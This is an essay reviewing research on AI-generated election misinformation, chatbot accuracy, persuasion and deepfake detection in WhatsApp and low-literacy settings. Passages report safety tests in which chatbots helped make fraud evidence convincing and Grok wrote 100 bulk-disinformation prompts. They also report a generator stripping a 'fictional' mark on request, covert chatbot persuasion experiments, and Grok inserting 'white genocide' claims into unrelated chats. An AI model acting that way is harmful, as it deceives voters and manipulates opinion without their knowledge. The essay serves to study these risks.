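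It is reasonable to worry most about organised people and to expect AI to make them more effective. A party with a chat group for every polling booth could have a language model write a separate message for each one, using details from local volunteers. A small party could use the same model but would lack the volunteers. No published study has shown a party doing this on a large scale, though it would be hard to detect in private groups.

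Nigeria's 2027 elections may provide better evidence. OECD's *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Threat to 2027 Nigerian Elections* (2026) reports the electoral commission's warning that synthetic content and targeted messages could undermine public trust. Legit.ng's *How Malicious AI Networks Will Threaten Nigeria's 2027 Elections* predicts that a small team could stir up tension in Hausa and Yoruba at the same time, which would once have taken a large staff. These are forecasts, and the fakes that fact-checkers describe in Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections* are simpler. One falsely showed the opposition politician Peter Obi with Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the 1990s, and another showed President Bola Tinubu having tea with Abacha in the same setting.

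## What is known about false text and wrong chatbot answers?

Nobody has estimated how much of the false text in private chats comes from language models, but chatbots' answers are easier to test. In 2026 the leading chatbots rejected well-known false claims about American elections, though many of their answers contained smaller errors. In British and American trials, chatbots instructed to persuade people often succeeded, but a field trial suggests that such conversations rarely happen unless somebody arranges them.

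A language model can mislead people in two ways. A party worker might ask one to write a rumour that a polling station has closed, then forward the text to 30 groups. Or a voter might ask a chatbot where to vote and get the wrong address. People in the groups receive the rumour without asking for it, from someone they know, and nothing in it shows that a model wrote it. The wrong address reaches only the voter who asked, who knows it came from a machine, and probably nobody meant to deceive her.

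Chatbots sometimes repeat misinformation that is already circulating. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who doubted the video and checked it with one of those tools could have become more convinced that it was true.

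### Why AI-written messages are hard to count

Detection software relies on statistical patterns in word choice, and a WhatsApp message may contain only a dozen words, which is too few to show many patterns. Many Indian messages also mix Hindi with English or spell Hindi in Latin letters, which makes them a poor match for a detector trained on formal English.

When people copy and edit messages, it becomes unclear which ones researchers should count as AI-generated. Suppose a man invents a rumour in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India, and asks ChatGPT to translate it into Hindi. His cousin then cuts half of it and adds a warning. A researcher could reasonably classify the message as AI-generated, because ChatGPT supplied some of the wording, or as human-written, because the man invented the rumour. The cousin's edits may also have removed whatever a detector would have recognised.

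Even a fairly good detector would give a very uncertain estimate. Because it would raise false alarms and miss some AI-written messages, researchers would have to work out the true share from three numbers:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Take an invented case in which the detector flags 6.3% of messages and has a recall of 70%. The answer depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags human writing:

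- at a false-alarm rate of 4%: 2.3 ÷ 66 = 3.5%
- at 5%: 1.3 ÷ 65 = 2%
- at 6%: 0.3 ÷ 64 = 0.5%

An error of one percentage point in either direction gives estimates that differ by a factor of seven. In Uttar Pradesh, human experts removed most of the false alarms by looking at the flagged images. They could not do the same for text, because people are also poor at recognising short AI-written messages. Garimella found no AI-written text in the 2023 pilot, but he could not tell whether there was none or he had missed it.

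Researchers could measure a detector's false-alarm rate on messages from before late 2022, when hardly anyone used a language model. The study of fear speech in Indian groups alone collected 2.7 million text messages from that period. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a sample of AI-written messages that people have edited and forwarded. A researcher who asked a model for 1,000 rumours would be testing the detector on cleaner text than people send in chats.

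### Will chatbots write falsehoods on request?

The Brennan Center tested chatbots between February and August 2026, using recurring falsehoods about American elections. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the tests in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Every chatbot the researchers asked helped them work out how to make false evidence of fraud convincing. The researchers then requested 100 prompts that anyone could paste into other AI tools to produce such evidence in bulk. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all 100. When the researchers used the prompts, every tool produced at least some deceptive material.

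Chatbots have also produced false text in images. According to Ahmed, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing that it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October. Meta AI had become more permissive, and produced a fake presidential order on postal voting, with some garbled words, that it had refused to make in April. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators and found real improvement at only one company.

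Any study of chats would count a fake order like this as an image, even though the misleading part is its text. Plain text is harder for a chatbot to screen. A request for a short Swahili notice telling parents that a clinic will close tomorrow is usually innocent, and the chatbot cannot check whether the clinic is really closing. Safeguards can block familiar lies about voting machines, but they can do little about a local rumour that looks like an ordinary announcement.

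### Chatbots inside WhatsApp

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is available in WhatsApp, so people can message it questions as they would a friend, without installing another app or learning to use a search engine. End-to-end encryption doesn't hide these questions from Meta, because Meta's system has to read them to reply.

Other companies' assistants depend on the interface that connects business software to WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy that barred general-purpose assistants from using it. The policy applies where AI is the main service, according to an opinion from CADE (2026), Brazil's competition authority. An airline, for example, can still use AI to answer questions about luggage. Meta alone decides whether the policy covers a service, which could matter to a charity that wants to offer health advice or fact-checks through a chatbot.

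Regulators have since forced Meta to readmit its rivals in some places. In March 2026, Meta let them return in Europe for a fee, which the European Commission considered as bad as a ban in practice. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced a June order requiring Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. The order can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

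Brazil reached a similar result. AI News' *After Europe, WhatsApp will let rival AI companies offer chatbots in Brazil* (2026) reported that Meta had set a price of $0.0625 per message there. At that price, ten replies a day to one user would cost the chatbot's provider about $19 a month, which would be hard to recover from a free service. In April, CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ruled that rivals must have access without extra charges and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply.

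Meta said in March that it would allow other chatbots on WhatsApp wherever the law required it. So unless a regulator has intervened, a user in Kenya or Pakistan may have only Meta AI to ask within the app. If Meta AI gets a local fact wrong, everyone who asks may receive the same error, and they would have to leave WhatsApp to compare its answer with another chatbot's.

People who cannot read can use chatbots by voice if the system handles their language. But voice also adds errors, because the software can mishear the question. If it correctly recognizes 90% of spoken questions and the model correctly answers 90% of those, only 81% of questions get a correct answer. Listeners who cannot read also have little use for a link to the source, so they have to judge the answer by how it sounds or ask someone else.

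### How accurate are the answers?

The leading chatbots no longer seem to endorse well-known falsehoods often. In another part of the Brennan Center's tests, researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots. None endorsed the claims, even when pressed.

The details were less reliable. One in three answers had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Many of the errors were minor. For example, Claude correctly explained why one bribed official could not rig an election, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to pages that the US government had taken down.

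The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation, got much better results by asking chatbots the kinds of questions voters ask. Between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google's AI. But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of queries about races for governor, which can mislead voters even if every name listed is correct.

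Newer falsehoods from foreign governments are a harder test, because reliable material about them may be scarcer online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots disputed most of the false stories. The AI summaries above search results did less well, but still disputed the stories more often than not. Search engine users see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot, so errors in the summaries may reach more people.

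Local voting rules are also difficult, because they vary between American states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that was right two years ago may now be wrong. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) gave each of six models 400 prompts about voting in ten states. They chose the states partly because their voting rules had recently changed, and checked whether the answers were complete and up to date.

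Chatbots probably give more wrong answers in Hausa and Swahili than in English, because models have far less written material in those languages to learn from. Urdu may have the same problem, but the gap may be smaller for Hindi and Portuguese, which have more material. These are expectations, and the actual error rates can't be estimated from American results. Some subjects may also have little coverage in any language, such as a rule about a Nigerian ward election that appears on only a few web pages. ISD calls subjects with little authoritative information "data voids" and has found that hostile groups can exploit them by publishing their own version.

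The number of people misled also depends on how often people ask. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). If a third of those conversations contained a factual error, as in the Brennan Center's tests, they would make up about 17 in every 10,000 of all American conversations with Claude. The rate could be quite different in a country where people have few other sources, and a wrong answer about a medicine could do more harm than one about ballot observers.

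### How persuasive is a conversation?

Chatbots can also be used to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved about 9 points towards the model's side. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

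The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to rate more than 466,000 claims and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. They also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

| | Average | Most persuasive combination |
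|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approx.) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. A person persuaded by the second kind of chatbot would hear about seven times as many false claims, and could repeat any of them in a family group chat. But the false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing.

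In the same trials, some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the text for GPT-4o (a difference of 2.94 points) and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5 (3.60 points). These figures imply that the text alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

The effect is large for a message that costs almost nothing to write, but it can't easily be generalised to forwarded rumours. The researchers paid people to read the argument and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. On WhatsApp, many recipients would scroll past a 200-word message. Those who read it would see a relative's name at the top, which might make the text more convincing than in the trial. The texts also argued for policies, and someone who accepts an argument about housing might still doubt a report of a riot.

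A chatbot conversation has other advantages over a forwarded message. The chatbot can answer the user's objections, and the user has usually chosen the subject and wants a reply. Nobody else sees the exchange, so a sceptical relative can't challenge what the chatbot says. But a conversation takes time and attention, whereas one forwarded text can reach hundreds of people who would never have asked about its subject.

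Velez and colleagues measured how much this matters outside a survey by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unaltered chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

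Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. The covert version had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added news and suggested topics to make it more likely. Those who did encounter it also changed their opinions little, perhaps because the chatbot made only a passing remark. A company whose chatbot argued more insistently would risk discovery, as happened in May 2025 when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

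This is reassuring about covert persuasion by a company, but less so about a campaign that starts the conversation. A party volunteer could message voters one by one and let a model write the replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested a similar situation in four experiments that did not tell people whether their partner was human, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions. Data donation, the best method for studying WhatsApp, would miss this kind of campaign because it excludes one-to-one chats.

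Voters might resist a chatbot's influence if they knew it was trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. Voters would not get this warning from a campaign that ran its chatbot under a volunteer's name.

### Can chatbots correct false beliefs?

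The same ability can reduce false beliefs. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found that conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' own study had a somewhat smaller effect. Unlike a general fact-check, a chatbot can respond to the particular evidence that convinced someone. It can also be tactful. Norden noticed that chatbots often praised users' patriotism or sympathised with their suspicions before presenting the facts.

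However, a chatbot's effect on conspiracy beliefs depends on its instructions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also strengthen these beliefs. The trials therefore support using a chatbot to correct false beliefs only if its provider wants it to be accurate and it has good information in the user's language.

How well corrections work may also depend on trust in the technology. *Just the Facts* (2026), which pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, examined trust in generative AI as a possible moderator. This trust could differ considerably between an American who uses a chatbot at work and a farmer who has just discovered one in WhatsApp. It could make the farmer more likely to accept both the chatbot's corrections and its mistakes.

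The large trials cannot settle this because they did not study people in low-literacy settings. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers in the UK and excluded anyone who failed a writing test. Velez and colleagues recruited American voters by email. A trial in rural India or northern Nigeria would need to use spoken conversations in local languages and measure both the accuracy of the answers in those languages and any change in belief.

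A study would also have to record who starts a conversation with a chatbot without being paid to. Someone who believes a rumour has little reason to ask a chatbot about it, so corrections may be as rare in ordinary use as covert persuasion was in the American trial. WhatsApp could make asking easier by putting the assistant next to the message, but users would still have to doubt the message before they thought to ask.

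## Are people with little schooling or digital experience easier to fool?

People with less schooling or weaker digital skills are somewhat worse at telling true news from false. We don't know whether AI-made fakes fool them more often, because we found no published test that included many people with low literacy. In listening tests, the quality of the fake mattered more than the listener's background.

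In *When Reality is Manufactured*, a Pakistani media scholar told Mazhar that awareness of misinformation in rural areas is "almost nonexistent". This opinion about awareness doesn't show that rural people are easier to fool, because a villager who has never heard of deepfakes may still doubt a clip if the politician in it has the wrong accent.

To test the claim, researchers would need to show the same AI-made and genuine items to people who differ in literacy or digital skill, and compare people of similar age, income and politics. *Digital Literacy and Vulnerability to Misinformation* (Ali and Qazi, 2022), a survey of 674 Facebook users in urban Pakistan, found weaker digital skills among older, poorer, less educated and female users. A simple comparison of skilled and unskilled users could therefore reflect the effect of age, income, education or gender. Researchers would also have to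 read the questions aloud to people who cannot read, and use measures of digital skill that suit people new to the internet, such as those in *Validated digital literacy measures for populations with low levels of internet experiences* (Ali, Raza and Qazi, 2023).

### Believing fakes and believing the truth

Researchers measure discernment, which is how much more often people believe true items than false ones. A study that counted only belief in fakes would rate someone who doubts everything as an excellent judge, even though that person would also ignore a genuine flood warning. Such a person is no better at telling true from false than someone who believes everything.

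A small experiment with AI-written text shows the difference this makes. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) took ten real articles from South African news outlets and had GPT-4o write a false version of each. They showed all 20 articles to 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities, including Germans, Zimbabweans and Brazilians. The table shows their results converted to average ratings, from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

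| | South Africans | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| True articles | 3.41 | 2.92 |
| False articles | 3.49 | 3.19 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | −0.08 | −0.27 |

The South Africans were more likely than the other group to believe both the false and the true articles, so looking at the false articles alone makes them seem more gullible. Neither group could tell true articles from false ones, and both rated the false versions slightly more believable.

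The sample is too small to rank the groups by how well they told true from false, and most participants were young and had studied beyond high school. The task was also hard, because the false versions kept much of the original reporting. One accurately repeated a police commissioner's accusations against senior officials but invented a grudge to explain them. A forwarded rumour is usually shorter and may be entirely made up, so the study is weak evidence of how people judge false text in a chat.

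### Schooling and digital skill

In the largest study of schooling, more than 66,000 people in 24 countries sorted news headlines into real and fake. Less educated people did worse, according to PANGEA Lab's *"Hot Paper" Spotlight* (2025), though ScienceAlert reports that the differences between groups were not large. The researchers accounted for age, gender and politics.

The quiz existed only in English (Ernst, 2025, *Profiling the susceptibility to misinformation*), so it left out most people with little schooling in India or Pakistan. Its lowest educational category was "High School or less", according to PsyPost's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*. That category groups people who finished secondary school with people who had little or no schooling, though anyone who completed a written quiz could presumably read. The study supports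 a modest effect of education among people who read English, but the effect could be larger or smaller among people with less schooling. In Indonesia, as mentioned earlier, better-educated people were more likely to believe falsehoods.

Evidence on digital skill is consistent with the headline quiz results. In Ali and Qazi's survey, people with lower digital literacy were worse at telling true news from false. They also shared less true news, so weak digital skills may limit the spread of accurate information as well as make people easier to fool. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested professionally made deepfakes in two experiments and found that political and digital literacy protected people from mistaken belief better than short warnings did. This is the most direct support for the common claim, but it falls short of the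 test described above because people with strong digital skills may differ in other ways too.

### Urdu and English voices

The best-known detection study in a South Asian language, *Deepfake Defense* (Munir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people could distinguish fake Urdu recordings from genuine ones. The researchers made the fakes with two text-to-speech systems, Tacotron and VITS, using sentences chosen to cover the sounds of the language. Listeners mistook about one in three fakes for real recordings, and the area under the curve was 0.63.

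The area under the curve is the chance that listeners find a randomly chosen fake clip more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, so a score of 0.63 is only modestly better than guessing.

If listeners could answer only "real" or "fake", the area under the curve is the average of their accuracy on fakes and on genuine clips. If they caught 67% of fakes and averaged 63% overall, they would have recognised about 59% of genuine clips (2 × 63 − 67). They would then have rejected about 41% of genuine clips, compared with the 33% of fakes they missed.

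The English figures used for comparison come from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which draws on 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The fake clips came from 138 voice systems, which the researchers grouped by how they were designed. In the table, the Urdu figure for genuine clips is the one just derived, and the English figure is the same in every row.

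| Language and source of the fakes | Fakes caught | Genuine clips recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu: Tacotron and VITS | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| English: all systems | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| English: commercial services | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| English: older designs like Tacotron | 75% | 64% | 70% |

The Urdu listeners did five points worse than the English-language players overall, but about as well as those players did against commercial voices. The technology in the last row is the closest match, and there the Urdu listeners were seven points behind. They may have been easier to fool, but other differences between the tests could also explain the gap. The players had chosen to play a game about deepfakes and learned the right answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. The genuine recordings also came from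 different collections, and noisy recordings are easy to mistake for fakes.

Differences in test materials could easily produce a gap of this size. The share of fakes that the English-language players caught varied by about 15 percentage points between commercial services and the newer "flow-matching" systems. The 63% figure is also close to results from other countries. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which people averaged 62% on audio, and *Human perception of audio deepfakes* reports 59% for Japanese and Spanish listeners. Images can be even harder to judge than audio. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports that 165 users averaged 54% in a web experiment with difficult AI-made pictures.

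In the English game, background made little difference. Native speakers had no significant advantage, and people who rated their computer skills from 1 to 4 out of 5 did equally well, while those who chose 5 scored about four points higher. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) also found no significant difference by computer skill for video deepfakes, though it did find differences by age and gender. These results don't refute the common claim, because even the self-described novices in the game had found the website and worked out how to play, which many people new to the internet could not do.

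### When nobody can tell

An older study helps explain why background often matters so little. In 2022, Frank, Herbert and colleagues tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China (*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, 2023). Each person judged either synthetic faces, synthetic voices or news articles written by GPT-3, mixed with an equal number of genuine items. Average accuracy was between 46% and 55% for every combination of country and format except German audio, where it was 59%.

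The Germans were probably not better listeners. The researchers thought the German fakes sounded more robotic and noisier than the English and Chinese ones, and among the participants who judged faces, the Germans did worse than the Americans and Chinese.

Age also mattered most for German audio. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy was 69% for the youngest Germans and 51% for the oldest, compared with 47% and 44% for faces. Sharper or more experienced listeners can notice the flaws in a fake, but everyone has to guess when it is nearly perfect. Education had only a slight effect even on German audio, but just 27 of the 822 Americans and 36 of the 912 Chinese in the analysis were in the lowest education group.

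If digital skill works as age did, its advantage in spotting flaws will shrink as generators improve. It could still help in other ways. Someone who knows how to search for a politician's official account can check a flawless clip, and someone who knows that voice cloning exists has a reason to check. Detection tests miss both advantages because they usually ask people to judge a clip on the spot and tell them that some clips are fake. A person who had never heard of deepfakes would learn about them from the instructions. The tests may therefore hide the difference between people who know about deepfakes and people who don't, which matters most when a voice note arrives without warning.

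### The Lahore experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026), from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), comes closer to that situation. It describes an experiment on how people with low digital literacy judge audio deepfakes. The researchers turned true and false news stories into synthetic speech and randomly varied the story and the public figure who seemed to be speaking.

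For example, some people might hear a true report of a rise in petrol prices in a minister's voice, while others hear the same report in an opposition leader's voice, or a false report in either voice. If listeners find the same report more convincing from the minister, the speaker made the difference. Every clip is synthetic, so listeners cannot identify the false reports by a metallic sound. The experiment therefore tests whether people can judge the content of a report rather than whether they can detect a synthetic voice. A listener who believes the true report is right about petrol prices, even though the minister never spoke those words.

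The project also examined how far people's prior beliefs and analytical ability shaped their answers. The results could show whether some people with little digital experience are much harder to fool than others. To compare them with experienced users, researchers would need to play the same clips to both groups.

No published results have turned up. *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations* (Ali, Qazi and Raza, 2023), which appears to be a related trial, was to test training methods on 2,800 people in Lahore by February 2024. The registry lists no paper or data for it either.

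### What people know about deepfakes

Interviews and surveys can show what people know and fear, but they cannot measure how often people are deceived. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women in Bengali. One, who had travelled around the country for a charity, said most people did not know deepfakes could exist. Another knew about manipulated images but did not know how to check one, and didn't always have the energy to try.

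Some of the harm these women described did not depend on anyone being deceived. A 23-year-old student, whom the researchers call Riya, had to leave her student organisations after peers circulated explicit images with her face manipulated. Participants said that people blame and shame women despite knowing such content is fake, so this harm might continue even if everyone could spot every deepfake.

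A survey can easily miss the people with the least experience. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wasi, Priti and colleagues (2025) set out to study deepfakes in "low-tech environments" in Bangladesh, but nearly all of their 73 respondents had higher education and only one lived in a rural area. All had heard of deepfakes, though 16% said they did not understand the term. About 92% worried that deepfakes would mislead their community. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) found that 90% of people in the United Kingdom were concerned, so educated young Bangladeshis seem about as worried as the British.

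More awareness of deepfakes may not bring better judgement. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021 and found that accuracy had hardly changed on fakes but had fallen from 73% to 64% on genuine recordings. They think people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. If so, someone in a village where few have heard of voice cloning might believe more fakes than a Londoner but also trust more genuine recordings. In a survey of Pakistani university students, Iqbal and Abbasi (2026), in *The Intersection of Deepfake Technology*, found that awareness of deepfakes mattered less when students judged credibility than how they thought and the context of a message.

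### Voice notes, video and crude fakes

Audio and video let makers of misinformation directly reach people who read little or not at all. Nigerian campaigners already played voice notes to such voters in 2023. A language model can now write a false script and a voice system can read it aloud. The usual warnings may not reach these listeners, because captions, fact-checks and "AI-generated" labels are mostly written.

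*Sounding Trustworthy* (2025), an online experiment with 150 people, found that participants trusted AI-generated political audio more than AI-generated images or video. Less realistic items made them more sceptical. The participants came from an online research panel and could presumably read, so the result may not apply to people who depend on voice notes for news.

On the other hand, voice systems have been trained on less recorded speech in languages such as Bhojpuri or Sindhi than in English, so a fake may mispronounce a village's name or give a local politician the accent of the capital. A farmer who has heard that politician speak at rallies could notice. The German recordings in Frank and colleagues' study suggest that poor quality helps listeners spot fakes. But the Urdu fakes, made with older technology, still fooled people about a third of the time, and any such protection will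 weaken as the systems improve.

The flaws in crude fakes may also protect some people more than others. A listener who has heard of voice cloning may recognise a flat, metallic voice as synthetic, while one who hasn't may blame a bad connection or a cheap phone. In languages that voice-cloning tools support poorly, fakes could therefore fool fewer people overall but leave a wider gap between experienced and inexperienced users. To test this, researchers would need to play both groups crude and polished fakes in the same language, along with genuine voice notes of equally poor sound quality.

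## Do existing loyalties and habits of trust decide what is believed?

Party loyalty and trust in the sender both seem to affect how people react to AI-made falsehoods, but neither alone determines the reaction. In a large Kenyan experiment, people dismissed a deepfake more readily when it attacked a candidate they supported, though sceptical comments attached to the clip also reduced the damage it did. Americans judge political videos by party too, so this isn't limited to poorer countries or WhatsApp. Trust in the sender may matter more in a family chat than on a social media feed, but the evidence for this is mostly from interviews.

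### Shortcuts for judging a message

Most people cannot easily check a clip, so they rely on simpler cues, such as who sent it. A woman may believe a clumsy fake voice note about a poisoned well if it comes from her brother, who is a nurse, but ignore a flawless one from a cousin who forwards nonsense every day.

People also compare a claim with what they already think about a party or a religion. People who already consider a politician corrupt are more likely to believe a deepfake of him taking a bribe, while his supporters may reject it at once.

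Repetition makes a claim familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem truer. During South Africa's 2024 elections, the same story sometimes appeared in several WhatsApp groups with slightly different wording, which gave a false sense of consensus, according to *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections*. A language model could produce such variations in seconds. But each repeat also gives someone another chance to object.

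General distrust of the media can keep people from believing a fake news bulletin, but it can also lead them to reject genuine reports and fact-checks of rumours. It may therefore lower belief in falsehoods without making people better at telling true from false.

### A corruption clip in Kenya

The largest experiment on these habits outside the West is Wack and Prochaska's *Making Sense of AI-Generated Disinformation* (2026). They showed 7,000 Kenyans an AI-generated clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme. The comments shown with the clip varied in scepticism.

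When the comments on the deepfake did not mention that it was synthetic, support for the politician fell. Sceptical comments restored only some of that support. Respondents also dismissed the deepfake more readily when it targeted a candidate they supported than when it targeted an opponent.

The researchers controlled the comments, so this is good evidence that other people's reactions can change a deepfake's effect. In a chat group, a sceptical comment would come from a relative or neighbour and might be more persuasive than a stranger's. But this only helps if someone writes one, and the study of viral messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia found hardly any corrections.

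A clip may do some damage even when viewers doubt it. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, presented the same false message from the same politician as a deepfake, a cheapfake and a real video in a false context. Participants rated the deepfake and the cheapfake low in credibility, but both left them with a mistaken belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician. A supporter who calls a clip fake may therefore still think a little less of the candidate.

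The Kenyan result may not extend to false text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged politicians' reputations substantially, while text-only fakes did not. A written rumour about the same corruption scheme might have done less harm in Kenya too, unless it came from someone the reader trusted.

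It is tempting to read the partisan difference as proof that loyal voters ignore evidence, but they could also be weighing it sensibly from different starting points. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate takes bribes, and an opponent thinks the chance is 50%. Both consider the clip four times as likely to appear if the candidate is corrupt as if he is honest. Each should multiply the odds of corruption by four:

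- supporter: 1 to 9 becomes 4 to 9, or 31%
- opponent: 1 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, or 80%

The opponent now thinks the candidate is probably corrupt and the supporter still doesn't, although both gave the clip the same weight. A supporter who ignored the clip would have stayed at 10%. Researchers can tell these two kinds of supporter apart only if they measure beliefs both before and after people watch the clip.

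### Invented supporters for Cape independence

Some South Africans want the Western Cape, the province around Cape Town, to become a separate country. The movement is small and its supporters are mostly white, so groups within it have used AI to invent non-white supporters to present their advertisements. These presenters give a false picture of who backs the cause, though they are not deepfakes because they don't depict real people.

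Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, tested whether the tactic wins over voters outside the movement's usual base. They recruited 1,025 people in the province through Prolific, an online survey panel, and analysed answers from 875. Of these, 441 were Black, 283 were Coloured (an official racial category in South Africa) and 151 were white. Most participants watched a video of an AI-generated man reading a script based on a real advertisement. Each was randomly assigned a Black, Coloured or white speaker. A control group saw no video.

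Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the movement, from 0 to 100, and guessed how many of 100 residents would vote for it. In the control group, average warmth was 65 among white participants, 42 among Coloured participants and 31 among Black participants.

The table shows standardised effects, which express a change relative to how much people's answers vary. The p-value in brackets is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the presenter's ethnicity had no effect. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

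| Comparison | Guess about others' support | Own warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Black presenter rather than white | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| Presenter of the viewer's own ethnicity, all viewers | 0.04 (0.27) | 0.03 (0.44) |
| Presenter of the viewer's own ethnicity, Black viewers only | 0.12 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.07) |

Only one of the six results is statistically significant by the usual test, and it concerns what Black viewers thought other people would do. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, an effect of 0.12 amounts to about 7 points out of 100. Wack and Parry conclude that presenters of the viewer's own ethnicity are more effective, but these figures don't justify so firm a conclusion. The study doesn't show that the tactic fails either, because the sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably.

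Half of the videos carried a note saying that AI tools had created them, but the note made no significant difference to support. People who rated their AI skills highly were more likely to think the video was AI-made, though the link was weaker when the presenter shared their ethnicity. That could mean a familiar-looking speaker makes people less suspicious. This result was exploratory, though, and some of the participants who rated themselves highly may just have noticed the note.

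The study provides little evidence about people who are new to the internet, since participants rated their own digital skills at 4.4 out of 5 on average. They also knew they would see political advertisements and received the video from researchers. A viewer who got the video from a fellow church member might react more to the sender than to the person shown in it.

### What people in Pakistan and India say about senders

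For *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), Sohail, Hassan and colleagues worked with 41 adults who earned less than the minimum wage of about $141 a month and described themselves as having low literacy. The researchers found them through contacts at factories and in areas that employ domestic staff, and interviewed 30 of them in Urdu about how they judge and share information.

Participants often first considered whether something looked or sounded real. If they were unsure, some asked an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader. Falsehoods also spread through the same relationships, because people accepted messages from close contacts without checking them. "If a trusted friend sends something, then you act on it," one participant said.

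Ten of the 30 participants said that people should ideally check suspicious stories against established news channels, such as Geo News and ARY News. One estimated that this would take 15 to 20 minutes, and participants rarely did it. They therefore rely on friends partly to save time, which doesn't mean that they reject professional journalism.

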